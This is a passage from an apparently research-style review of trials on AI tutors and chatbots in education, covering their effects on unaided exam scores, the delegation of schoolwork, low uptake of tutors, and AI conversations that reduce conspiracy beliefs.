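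AI could also give people hints when they need them, which a weekly class can't do. If someone says a herbal tea cured her cold, the AI could ask how long colds usually last without the tea. Gick and Holyoak's participants often needed only a hint to use what they already knew. But someone who always receives a hint may never learn to ask the question herself, so researchers would need to test her later without the AI.

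Adults are the hardest group to reach. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review on the Bihar programme describes teaching these lessons to people who have left school as an unsolved problem. The Ugandan podcast reached adults, but only because research assistants brought it to them. An AI could replace passive listening with questions and exercises, but adults would have to choose to use it.

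## Trials of AI tutors and chatbots as study aids

A student stuck on a maths problem can ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT why her method failed, or she can ask for the answer and copy it down. The second choice is delegation, which means having the AI do the work she would have learned from. Either way she ends up with a solved problem, so only a test taken without help can show whether she learned anything.

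Developers have tried to discourage delegation by building guided AI tutors, which give hints and questions instead of finished answers.

### How a chatbot becomes a tutor

A guided tutor usually runs on the same kind of model as a general chatbot. Much of the difference is in the prompt, the written instructions the model receives before the student types anything. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) built a tutor for a Turkish high school from GPT-4, a model that ChatGPT also used. For each practice problem, the prompt included a correct solution, common student mistakes and advice on how to respond to them, all supplied by teachers. It also included an instruction to give hints step by step without revealing the answer.

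Some tutors also track learners' mistakes. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) describes Medly, a platform for English secondary schools that connects language models to material on the exam syllabus. It identifies a pupil's weak areas, adjusts the difficulty of the questions and marks written answers by the exam board's criteria.

Human tutors can also check an AI's messages before pupils see them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of this approach by Google and Eedi, a maths platform that hundreds of British schools use. The model received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind it. A human tutor then approved, edited or replaced every message it drafted. The tutors sent 74% of the messages unchanged, and a later review found five factual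 errors in 3,617 drafts. The most common reason for tutors to step in was that the AI kept asking questions after the pupil had run out of patience.

### A plain chatbot and a hint-giving tutor in Turkey

Bastani and colleagues tested their tutor in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without laptops, books or notes. During the practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had either the hint-giving tutor or a plain chatbot, which had instructions to help the student but no teachers' solutions and no rule against giving answers. Bastani and colleagues report these average marks, adjusted for differences between the groups:

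| What students had while practising | Practice problems | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot as well | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving tutor as well | 65% | 32% |

Compared with practising without AI, the plain chatbot raised practice marks by almost half but lowered exam marks by about a sixth, or 0.19 SD. The hint-giving tutor more than doubled practice marks but did not improve exam marks. Students who used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

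The plain chatbot more likely did harm because students copied its answers and missed the practice than because it taught them wrong methods. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent this repeatedly for each of the 57 practice problems, the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. But if wrong methods were the cause, students should have done especially badly on exam questions that matched the problems it got wrong. Its errors of logic, by far the most common kind, greatly reduced practice marks but had no clear effect on the matching exam questions.

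The trial can't show which safeguard mattered, because the tutor both withheld answers and had correct solutions to work from. It also covered only one subject in one school. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that they had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions. Still, the tutor's large benefit during practice disappeared on the exam, even though each question closely resembled a practice problem and students hardly needed to apply what they had learned to new kinds of problems.

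### After-school sessions in Nigeria

Later trials in poorer countries had better results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank programme in nine state schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Students aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions over six weeks, working in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers started each session with a prepared prompt for the chatbot to act as a tutor, then walked round and kept the pairs on task.

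Students who had won a place in the programme by lottery scored 0.24 standard deviations (SD) higher in English on a paper test afterwards than those who had not. The often-cited gain of 0.31 SD includes questions about AI and digital skills, which students who had spent six weeks at a computer were bound to find easier. The gain of 0.21 SD on the school's own English exam is more convincing because that exam covered the whole year's work.

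The main weakness is that students who lost the lottery got no extra sessions of any kind. The winners had up to 18 more hours of English with a teacher in the room, and those hours would probably have produced some of the gain even if the students had used a textbook. Also, only 759 of the 1,328 students who entered the lottery took the final test, including 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers. De Simone and colleagues estimated how much the missing students could have distorted the results, and the effect stayed positive. The effect also depended a good deal on one large school. Without that school, the gain on the full test fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the analysis for the World Bank and got the same figures, which rules out calculation errors but not problems with the design.

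De Simone and colleagues also project that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD. The top of that range exceeds Bloom's two sigma. The projection assumes that every session adds as much as the one before, which is very unlikely over a whole year, since programmes usually produce the easiest gains first and students get bored.

### Gemini in maths lessons in Sierra Leone

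Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial, run with the organisation Fab AI, that mostly avoids the problem of extra hours. It enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes, chosen at random, were supposed to spend half their normal maths lessons using Guided Learning, a setting in the Gemini chatbot that favours questions over answers. Pupils shared a device in pairs, and the teacher introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. Teachers in both groups had the same training.

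An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49. Extra teaching time probably doesn't explain the difference, although some classes used Gemini for more than 24 hours, about as long as eight weeks of maths lessons. The recorded conversations differed greatly from those in Turkey. Pupils mainly sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and 2% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution.

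Stronger pupils gained much more. The estimated benefit rose by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation in a pupil's starting score, so a pupil one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45 SD, and a pupil one standard deviation below average only about 0.06. Students in Nigeria who started with better marks or came from richer families also gained more. In Malawi, by contrast, the pupils who benefited from Wikipedia were the weaker ones. A chatbot may be harder for a pupil to use than an encyclopaedia, because she has to put her confusion into words before it can help. Google suspects that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers are the main barriers. For some of the poorest Nigerian students, the sessions were among their first experiences of using a computer.

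Google was also surprised that 69% of the pupils used Gemini for at least the 12 hours requested. Take-up of new educational tools is often around 5%, but that figure is for voluntary use, and these pupils' teachers had put Gemini in the lesson plan.

### Tools that university teachers designed

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, also let teachers design the AI. The trial involved 42 instructors, 55 classes and 7,200 students, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Each instructor wrote a proposal for a tool, and a lottery then decided whether the class would get it that term or at least a term later. Instructors built coaches that question students about their reasoning, tutors that produce practice problems, and role-plays in which students interview simulated people at a company.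 Allowing ChatGPT for homework did not count as a tool, so the trial measures what the new tools added to whatever AI the students were already using.

Li and colleagues compared how much exam marks had changed since earlier terms in classes with and without the AI tools (a difference-in-differences design). They counted only supervised exams in which students could not use AI. The tools raised marks by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally and by 0.32 when each student did. Instructors in both groups had designed a tool and received technical support, so planning alone can't explain the gain.

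The result is less precise than the thousands of students might suggest, because it rests on 44 classes in particular terms. The class-level effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.51 SD. Li and colleagues had dropped ten other classes because students might have used AI in the exam, which was sensible but not planned in advance. Their main calculation also left out two classes whose instructors never properly introduced the tool, but calculations that included them gave similar results.

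Two members of the team, Hamsa Bastani and Sungu, had worked on the Turkish trial. Li and colleagues think their results were better because teachers who knew their classes had designed the tools, whereas earlier studies imposed one tool on everyone. They list a university trial of AI tutoring built into courses among the earlier studies with negative results. But their trial can't test their explanation, because no class received a tool designed by someone else.

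Putting teachers in charge does not guarantee success either. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a draft study, "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", which followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of Turkish private schools. Sungu, who also worked on that study, suspects that the teachers let AI write their lesson plans and homework with little input of their own, just as he had seen students delegate their work to it.

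### AI compared with human teaching

An AI tutor that beats a textbook may still be worse than a good teacher. Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared a carefully designed AI tutor with an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. Each of the 194 physics undergraduates in the study learned one topic from the tutor and another in the class. They learned more from the tutor, and in less time, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026). *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) adds that these gains were immediate, so they may not have lasted.

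In the trial by Google and Eedi, 165 pupils got help whenever they missed the first question on a maths topic. The most demanding measure was whether they could answer the first question on the next topic. They answered it correctly 66% of the time after a session with the supervised AI, 61% after one with a human tutor and 56% after reading a prepared hint. The AI's advantage over the hint is unlikely to be chance, but its advantage over the human tutor could easily be. A person checked every message from the AI, so the trial can't show how well it would have done alone.

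Northcutt and colleagues tested AI tutors that worked without supervision. Participants, mostly students aged 18 to 23, answered questions like those in the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, and took a second test after an hour of tutoring. Human tutors taught one group by live video, 13 AI tutors taught another by typed chat, and a third group watched unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did. Human tutors raised scores by an estimated 0.6 points more than AI tutors, with a margin of error from 2.2 points in the humans' favour to 1 point in the AI's.

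The researchers had decided to call the two equivalent if the whole range lay within about 4 points of zero, and it did. They could show equivalence for the mathematical questions alone but not for the verbal ones, where human tutors had the higher average in all three areas. One of the AI tutors that matched the humans cost less than seven cents a session, compared with $75 an hour for a human tutor. But the comparison covers only one hour, and a human tutor's advantages, such as noticing that a student has stopped trying, may matter more over many hours.

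*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang and Ribeiro, 2024) describes an AI system that advises human tutors and never talks to pupils. According to De Simone and colleagues, it raised the share of pupils who mastered a maths topic by 4 percentage points in a trial with more than 1,000 American pupils.

### Learning with an ordinary chatbot

Outside these programmes, people mostly use general chatbots, with nobody to write the prompt for them. The experiment by Contractor and Reyes is especially useful here because the students allowed to use AI could use it however they liked. Undergraduates wrote an essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, then took a test without it. Those who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 SD higher the same day and 0.21 SD higher a week later. The second result is less certain. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.068),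 slightly above the usual 5% limit.

Cheating may have inflated the first result. Students in the AI group more often admitted breaking the rules of the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the effect to 0.15 SD. A week later, nobody broke the rules, and the AI group also wrote better unaided essays, by 0.24 SD.

Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a model in which a student divides her effort between reading and writing. Both add to her knowledge, but she also wants a good mark for her essay. AI can tutor her, so that she learns more from each bit of reading, or it can write the essay.

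Suppose a student gains one point of knowledge from each unit of effort she puts into reading and half a point from each unit she puts into writing. Without AI, she puts ten units into each and gains 15 points. If AI explanations raise the value of reading to 1.3 points per unit, she might put 12 units into reading, keep ten for writing, and gain 20.6 points. If she also lets AI write the essay, she learns nothing from writing, and she has less reason to read because her knowledge no longer affects her mark. If she then puts only eight units into reading, she gains 10.4 points, fewer than she would have without AI.

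In this model, a student delegates her essay to AI if the AI's version is good enough compared with her own. The more she values the knowledge, the better the AI's version has to be. Before AI, a student who cared only about her mark had to learn something to earn it. The model also implies that delegation will become more tempting as AI improves. Students at least have a reason to check the work of a chatbot that is right half the time, like the one in Turkey.

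The students' chat logs fit the model. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each type of AI user and the students who were not allowed to use AI.

| How students used AI | Essay written with AI | Unaided test, same day | Unaided essay, a week later | Unaided test, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To help them work, mainly by explaining | +0.09 | +0.34 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
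| To explain and to write | +0.89 | +0.58 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| To do the work for them | +1.50 | +0.29 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

Students who had AI do the work handed in by far the best essays, but a week later they no longer had an advantage. Only about six students used AI this way, and students chose how to use it, so the less interested ones may have been more likely to have AI do the work.

Overall, students in this experiment gained more from being tutored by the AI than they lost by delegating work to it, but the conditions favoured learning. Students had to stay in the room and had little else to do, so they gained nothing by finishing the essay quickly, whereas at home they could move on to something else as soon as it was done.

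People may also expect too much of AI. The students who had been forbidden to use it guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by about 25 percentage points, while those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3. The real effect was about 4 points.

### The average across trials

Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other randomised studies that gave some learners AI and then tested everyone without it. The average effect was 0.19 SD, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. That would move an average student to about the 58th percentile and is about two-thirds of the average effect of human tutoring. The 14 studies include the trials in Turkey, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, so the average doesn't independently confirm them.

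The results it combines vary widely, from a loss of 0.19 SD with the plain chatbot in Turkey to a gain of 0.86 SD among engineering students who followed a structured set of prompts. Some of the largest gains come from small studies, such as one of 70 dental students in Cyprus. In a much larger study, 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto with or without ChatGPT, and using ChatGPT made no clear difference to what they learned.

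Guidance seems to explain some of the variation. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave learners the same AI but steered some of them towards using it to learn, for example by withholding answers or making them take notes. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six, usually by 0.1 to 0.2 SD. In one of the two exceptions, the Nottingham study, written advice made students less likely to paste questions into ChatGPT but did not improve their exam marks. Too much restriction can also reduce the benefit. In a Berlin experiment, students who could use an AI tutor from the start gained 0.34 SD, while those who had to read alone for the first ten minutes gained only 0.13 SD, a gain that could be due to chance.

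Some widely quoted averages are much less trustworthy. In 2026, a journal retracted a much-cited meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) of ChatGPT and learning, so its figures are unreliable. As Li and colleagues point out, a common problem in this research is that some studies test students while they can still use AI. Measured that way, the plain chatbot in Turkey would count as a great success, because it raised marks by almost half. Contractor and Reyes avoid this problem by including only unaided tests.

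### Adults learning at work

Adults usually learn new skills while trying to get a job done, which gives them a strong reason to delegate the work to AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied software developers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Contractor and Reyes report that those who used AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Developers who asked the AI to explain its code did better than those who only had it write or repair code. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start.

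Other studies of work are more encouraging. Customer-support staff seem to have learned something from an AI assistant. Adults with little education who improved with AI kept some of that improvement on a follow-up task without it. Using an AI that drafted documents improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why the AI's draft was better or worse than their own, while the juniors could only accept it. If so, people learn most from watching AI work in fields they already understand, and a member of the public asking about vaccines or tariffs is in the same position as the junior lawyers.

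### Short trials and interested developers

None of these trials shows what happens to people who learn with AI for years. Contractor and Reyes gave students 35 minutes with AI, and the school programmes lasted between four sessions and about two months. Li and colleagues covered whole terms, but their exams came at the end of the course. Hardly any trial retested people later, and those that did seldom waited more than a week. When people taught lessons on judging treatment claims, some of the effect faded within a year, and there is no reason to expect the effects of AI lessons to last longer.

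Google tested its own products in both Sierra Leone and Britain. It took some good precautions in Sierra Leone, such as publishing its plan in advance and hiring outsiders to write the tests. It is running similar trials in other countries and has promised to publish reports on them. Its results will deserve much more trust if it reports unsuccessful trials as promptly as it reported the one in Sierra Leone.

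Independent evaluations are better still, and Harrison and colleagues conducted one of Medly in English schools. Pupils either used Medly for about half an hour a week or spent the same time revising however they liked. After four weeks, the Medly group scored 0.33 SD higher on science questions. However, 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and more of them were from the comparison group. AI also marked the answers, although class teachers checked the marks.

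Careful trials also take so long that the product may have changed by the time the results appear. Google replaced the model in Gemini during the Sierra Leone trial, and the chatbot that got half of the Turkish maths problems wrong is now several generations old. Harrison and colleagues suggest running many small randomised trials quickly and repeating them as the product changes. Newer models make far fewer mistakes, which should make them better tutors, but students can still copy answers just as easily, and copying seems to be why the Turkish students learned less.

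### What the tests leave out

Almost all of these trials tested people on a subject they were studying. The 14 studies that Contractor and Reyes combined covered mathematics, programming, languages, physics, economics, engineering and medicine. Learning one of these subjects is different from learning the general skill of judging whether evidence supports a claim. For example, a pupil who has learned from an AI tutor how to solve equations may still believe that a herbal tea cured her cold.

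A few results come closer to measuring reasoning. In the unaided essays that Contractor and Reyes collected after a week, the students who had been allowed to use AI improved most in their use of evidence and examples, by 0.35 SD. But they were writing about the topic they had studied, carbon capture, and knowing more about it makes it easier to give examples of its problems. GRE questions are supposed to test reasoning, but the AI tutors that Northcutt and colleagues studied had coached people on the same types of question. Pupils in the British trial did better on the next maths topic, which is some evidence of transfer, though the platform had designed each topic to build on the last.

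The participants were also nearly all pupils, students or people learning something for work. Researchers could adapt the Ugandan podcast trial to test whether AI helps other adults reason. They could offer some adults an AI that discusses treatment claims with them, record how many use it, and a year later test everyone on new claims, without help.

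## Studies of AI use without close supervision

In most trials of AI tutors, a teacher or researcher chose the tool, set aside time for it and stayed in the room. Outside trials, people use whatever chatbot is on their phone for whatever they like, or use none. Unsupervised pupils seem to use general chatbots a great deal, mostly to avoid work, and rarely use AI tutors.

### Homework in a Chinese county

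*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers 26,811 secondary students in a county in central China over 30 months. Schools there collect weekend homework through a website that records each student's marks and when they open and submit each assignment. The local education bureau supplied these records, along with the results of monthly exams that students take without books or devices.

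In June 2025, the students reported whether they used generative AI and the month they started. Hardly any had used it in September 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey, mostly through Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Strömberg and colleagues used difference-in-differences, with students who never started using AI as the comparison group.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of using AI |
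|---|---|
| Homework marks | 18% higher after about six months |
| Time per assignment | 19 minutes less, from about 64 minutes |
| Monthly exams | 20% lower after about six months |
| High school entrance exam | 7% lower on average; 24% lower after two years or more |
| College entrance exam | 7% lower on average; 18% lower after two years or more |

The percentages are relative to the average score of students not using AI. Entrance exam results fell more slowly because those exams cover several years of material, including what students learned before they started using AI. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, writes that overall performance on the high school exam had fallen by 24% by June 2025, but that figure applies only to the earliest users.

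The time records suggest that the losses came from students delegating their work to AI. Students who didn't use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished in less time, and half took less than 45 minutes. These quick finishers got very high homework marks but very low exam marks.

Some AI users still spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment. They got better homework marks than non-users who spent as long, and did about as well in exams. Their exam scores before AI had been about average, so they weren't simply the best students. But they may have had stricter parents or been better at learning from a chatbot.

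Monthly exam scores fell by 24% among the third of students who had started with the highest marks and by 16% among the third who had started with the lowest, so AI narrowed the gap by setting the strong students back further. The losses were larger in social sciences such as politics and geography (27%) than in mathematics (22%) or Chinese (9%). Most trials of AI tutors have covered mathematics, programming or languages, so they may have missed the subjects where delegating work to AI does the most harm.

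Rational ignorance is a poor explanation for this behaviour, because the entrance exams decide which high school or university a student can attend, so these students had far more to gain from learning than a voter does. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that many students didn't notice the harm to their learning. Students' exam scores fell gradually while their homework marks rose, and students often mistake the effort of working through a problem for a sign that they are learning badly. Each teacher usually saw only one subject, and a fall of this size in one subject is unusual but not alarming.

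### How far to trust the Chinese results

Nobody assigned the students to use AI, so those who started might have done worse anyway. Before they started, their exam scores were almost the same as those of the students who never did, and the two groups' scores had risen and fallen together. But something could have gone wrong in a student's life just as he started using AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents who move away for work, which is common in parts of China and tends to hurt children's schoolwork.

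Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five of all the students not using AI had their exam scores fall by more than 20% over six months. This is a good reply because nearly everyone was a non-user in 2022 and 2023, so if family troubles often caused such large falls, many non-users' scores should have dropped that much. The World Bank's article acknowledges that such shocks probably explain only a little of the effect.

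The starting dates are another weakness, because students had to remember them. Teachers told them to check when they registered with each chatbot, but nobody knows how many did. If students had reported starting later than they did, their scores would have begun to fall before the reported date, and Strömberg and colleagues found no sign of this. They argue that reporting too early a date would only make the effect appear to build up more slowly.

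The earliest start dates students reported are hard to believe, however. The study estimates that the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, perhaps because students and teachers were adapting. To check that the decline wasn't due to different students starting later, Strömberg and colleagues followed a fixed group who said they had begun in October 2022. But OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, China blocked it, and Doubao didn't appear until August 2023, so it is unclear what these students could have used for homework in October. Few students reported starting this early, so these dates hardly affect the main results, but the evidence that the harm has been shrinking depends on them.

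Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, also points out that the website measured the time between opening and submitting an assignment, which may differ from the time spent working, and that the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. The lack of information about the exams matters less because the losses were similar on county-wide exams, where students at different schools answered the same questions, and because outside experts set and marked the entrance exams.

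The size of the effect is the hardest part to accept. A 20% fall in average monthly scores equals 1.4 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 8th. The gain from AI sessions in Nigeria was less than a quarter as large. Strömberg and colleagues point out that a student's good and bad results even out when seven to nine subjects are averaged. Averages therefore vary less between students than scores in a single subject do, and the same fall equals more SDs. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84 SD.

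They also say that their results resemble those from Turkey, where practising with a plain chatbot lowered exam marks by about a sixth. But a percentage drop in an average mark depends heavily on how hard the test is, and the Turkish exam was so hard that students without AI averaged only 32%. Measured in standard deviations, the Chinese loss in mathematics was more than four times as large as the Turkish one. The Turkish students had only four sessions, which could explain some of the difference.

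The Chinese students' loss is also hard to explain by homework alone. They spent about two and a half hours less on it each week, only 5% or 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students were probably delegating other schoolwork too, and that those who skip practice get less out of later lessons. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't measure either. The study is good evidence that unsupervised use harmed most of these students' learning, but weaker evidence that the harm was as large as 1.4 SD.

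### American maths problems before and after ChatGPT

American data suggest the same thing and don't rely on anyone's memory. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million records spanning ten years from ALEKS, an online maths platform. Most of the team work for McGraw Hill, the company that runs ALEKS.

The study compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem is much harder to delegate because she has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students had simply become faster at maths, they should have sped up on both.

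In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use AI. In a related college placement test, students sped up on word problems only when they were unsupervised.

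Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at questions that the supervised placement test had chosen at random. The odds of answering a word problem correctly had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60 students in 100 would have got a question right before, about 53 would now, though the true figure could be anywhere from 46 to just under 60. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, so a college that relied on those tests would have concluded that its students were getting much better at maths.

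A 25% fall in the odds equals about 0.16 SD by a common conversion, which is close to the Turkish result and much smaller than the Chinese one. The figure is an average over everyone who took the test, including students who never used AI, so the loss among those who delegated was probably larger.

### AI tutors that pupils ignored

Riley argues that students don't need persuading to use generative AI, unlike earlier educational software, which often helped only the 5% or so of students who used it as intended. That is true of general chatbots. Recent polls cited by The Economist, in an article excerpted on Slashdot, found that 94% of British undergraduates and 93% of German ones use AI in their studies. But AI tutors, which give students more work instead of less, have had much the same trouble as the older software.

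In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) ran randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with 174 pupils in one American school district and 181 in another. The pupils were in grades 1 to 5, and most came from poor families. Schools or after-school clubs were supposed to give them at least two 30-minute sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks. Some randomly chosen pupils also had a human helper who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading.

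Among pupils without a helper, 39% in the first district and 47% in the second never used the AI tutor. Average use, including pupils who never logged in, was 2.2 minutes a week in one district and 5.2 in the other. The company that made the tutor says pupils typically need at least 30 minutes a week to benefit. Better readers were more likely to use the tutor.

In most weeks pupils didn't use the tutor at all. In the weeks when they did, they averaged 13 minutes in one district and 26 in the other, so boredom probably isn't the main reason for the low use. Six-year-olds don't set their own schedules, so the adults must be partly responsible. Use also varied greatly between schools. At one school in the second district, pupils used the tutor in about 14 of 30 weeks, and at the other in fewer than 4 of 21.

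Helpers raised use by about one minute a week in the first district, an increase that could be due to chance, and by 4.4 minutes in the second. Pupils with helpers also read 71% more stories in the first district and 80% more in the second. Their reading scores did not improve.

Older pupils with a fixed daily session still avoided talking to their AI tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The trial randomly assigned some grades to spend their remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, a website of maths exercises and videos, with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, that gives hints but not answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other software.

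Nearly all the pupils (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which he made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but an open chat window doesn't help a pupil put his confusion into words, and pupils messaged it no more than before.

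The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. These figures include pupils who left the sessions once their maths had improved. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole year. Both estimates are about what Oreopoulos and Low would have expected from the exercises without AI, so the trial gives little reason to think that Khanmigo itself taught the pupils much.

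### What a few minutes a week can teach

The exercises themselves do work, but slowly. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames, Brunskill and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 200,000 American students whose school districts had bought a Khan Academy programme. It compared classes that had the same teacher but used the website different amounts, because students who choose to practise more are probably keener anyway. This method can't rule out that a teacher who assigns more practice one year is also making more effort in other ways. Two of the researchers work at Khan Academy, according to Stanford University (2026).

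Classes that practised for 6.6 hours over the year, about 11 minutes a week, gained 0.031 SD, or roughly 0.005 SD per hour. At the recommended 30 minutes a week, the projected gain was 0.085 SD. Stronger students gained the most, partly because they practised more.

An experiment in Indian boarding schools suggests how much supervision can add. The schools already had Khan Academy, and some, chosen at random, also got a staff member whose only job was to make sure pupils used it properly. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (2026), Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal report that the supervision raised use from 7 to 47 minutes a week and maths scores by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. That is a gain of about 0.024 standard deviations for each of the roughly 21 extra hours of practice. Some of the gain probably came from the supervisor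 making every hour more productive.

The trial of Gemini in Sierra Leone falls between these two rates, at roughly 0.016 SD per hour. The table applies all three rates to 30 weeks of use. The first two rows roughly match how much the American pupils used the AI reading tutor on their own, and the third shows the recommended amount.

| Use per week | Total over 30 weeks | At the American Khan Academy rate | At the Sierra Leone rate | At the Indian rate |
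|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 hour | 0.005 SD | 0.016 SD | 0.024 SD |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 hours | 0.012 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.06 SD |
| 30 minutes | 15 hours | 0.07 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.36 SD |

At the Sierra Leone rate, two to five minutes a week would produce a gain of about 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 51st or 52nd.

These rates may not apply to the reading tutor. The pupils in Sierra Leone were older, studied maths, and used Gemini in long lessons that a teacher introduced and discussed, so their gain per hour includes whatever the teacher added. A young child who logs on for a few minutes may spend much of that time finding her place. The three rates also differ by a factor of five, even though all come from maths.

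Helpers added only about 22 minutes of use per pupil in the first district and 98 in the second over the whole trial. Even at the Sierra Leone rate, that much extra use would raise reading scores by less than 0.03 SD, while the margins of error were about ±0.17 SD and ±0.28 SD. Robinson and colleagues could not have detected such a small gain, so their result provides very little evidence on whether the AI tutor can teach reading to a child who uses it.

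A better tutor wouldn't solve this by itself. If one product taught twice as much per hour as another but pupils used it for two minutes a week instead of five, they would learn less from it. The Beijing students came to like foreign news after small payments got them to try it, and pupils might come to like AI tutors in the same way. But 96% of the Tennessee pupils tried Khanmigo, and most still rarely asked it for help.

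### Learning and getting things done

People use general chatbots to learn. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. Figures from OpenAI and from Chatterji and colleagues' *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) indicate that people of college age send nearly half of its messages, and that more than a quarter of those messages relate to learning. Messages about learning from this age group alone therefore make up roughly an eighth of all ChatGPT messages.

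But a message can relate to learning even if the student learns little, as when she asks the chatbot to write her essay. The Chinese students used AI most for maths, and their maths scores fell by more than a fifth.

For adults, delegation is often harmless. Someone who has a chatbot write a letter to his landlord usually wants the letter, not practice in writing letters. Delegation matters more when he asks whether a herbal tea cures colds. A correct answer would make his belief more accurate, but if the chatbot weighs all the evidence for him, he gets no practice weighing it himself.

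It would be hard to tell whether AI use is making adults worse at reasoning. The Chinese and American researchers could detect the damage to students because schools and colleges regularly test them without AI. Few adults take such tests, so they could lose the skill without anyone noticing, including themselves.

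## Experiments in which people discuss their beliefs with AI

Everyone who reads a fact-check gets the same correction, whatever their reason for believing the claim. Suppose a man thinks NASA faked the moon landings because the flag seems to wave in the photographs. An article about the rocks the astronauts brought home won't address his reason. If he tells a chatbot this, it can reply that a rod along the flag's top edge held it out.

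A conversation like this might correct his belief about the moon landings. There is strong evidence that conversations with AI can correct people's beliefs and change their opinions on questions that facts alone don't settle, such as whether the government should pay everyone an income. These conversations might also make people better at judging the next claim they meet, but there is very little evidence of this.

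### Answering people's own reasons

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the experiments that began this research. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI model summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against their reasons over several rounds, after which participants rated the sentence again.

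Belief fell by about a fifth on average. The effect was much the same two months later, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand note in *Just the Facts* (2026). By comparison, the fact-check about Arizona's election lost about 60% of its effect in six weeks.

*Just the Facts* reports two further experiments, with 2,193 American believers in total, that tested which features of the conversation made it work by changing one at a time.

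| Experiment | What participants got | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | The AI argued with evidence, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| First | The AI aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| First | A warning that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | A conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | The AI tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
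| Second | The AI argued with evidence, as in 2024 | 14.6 |
| Second | One message answering their reasons, with no conversation | 11.8 |
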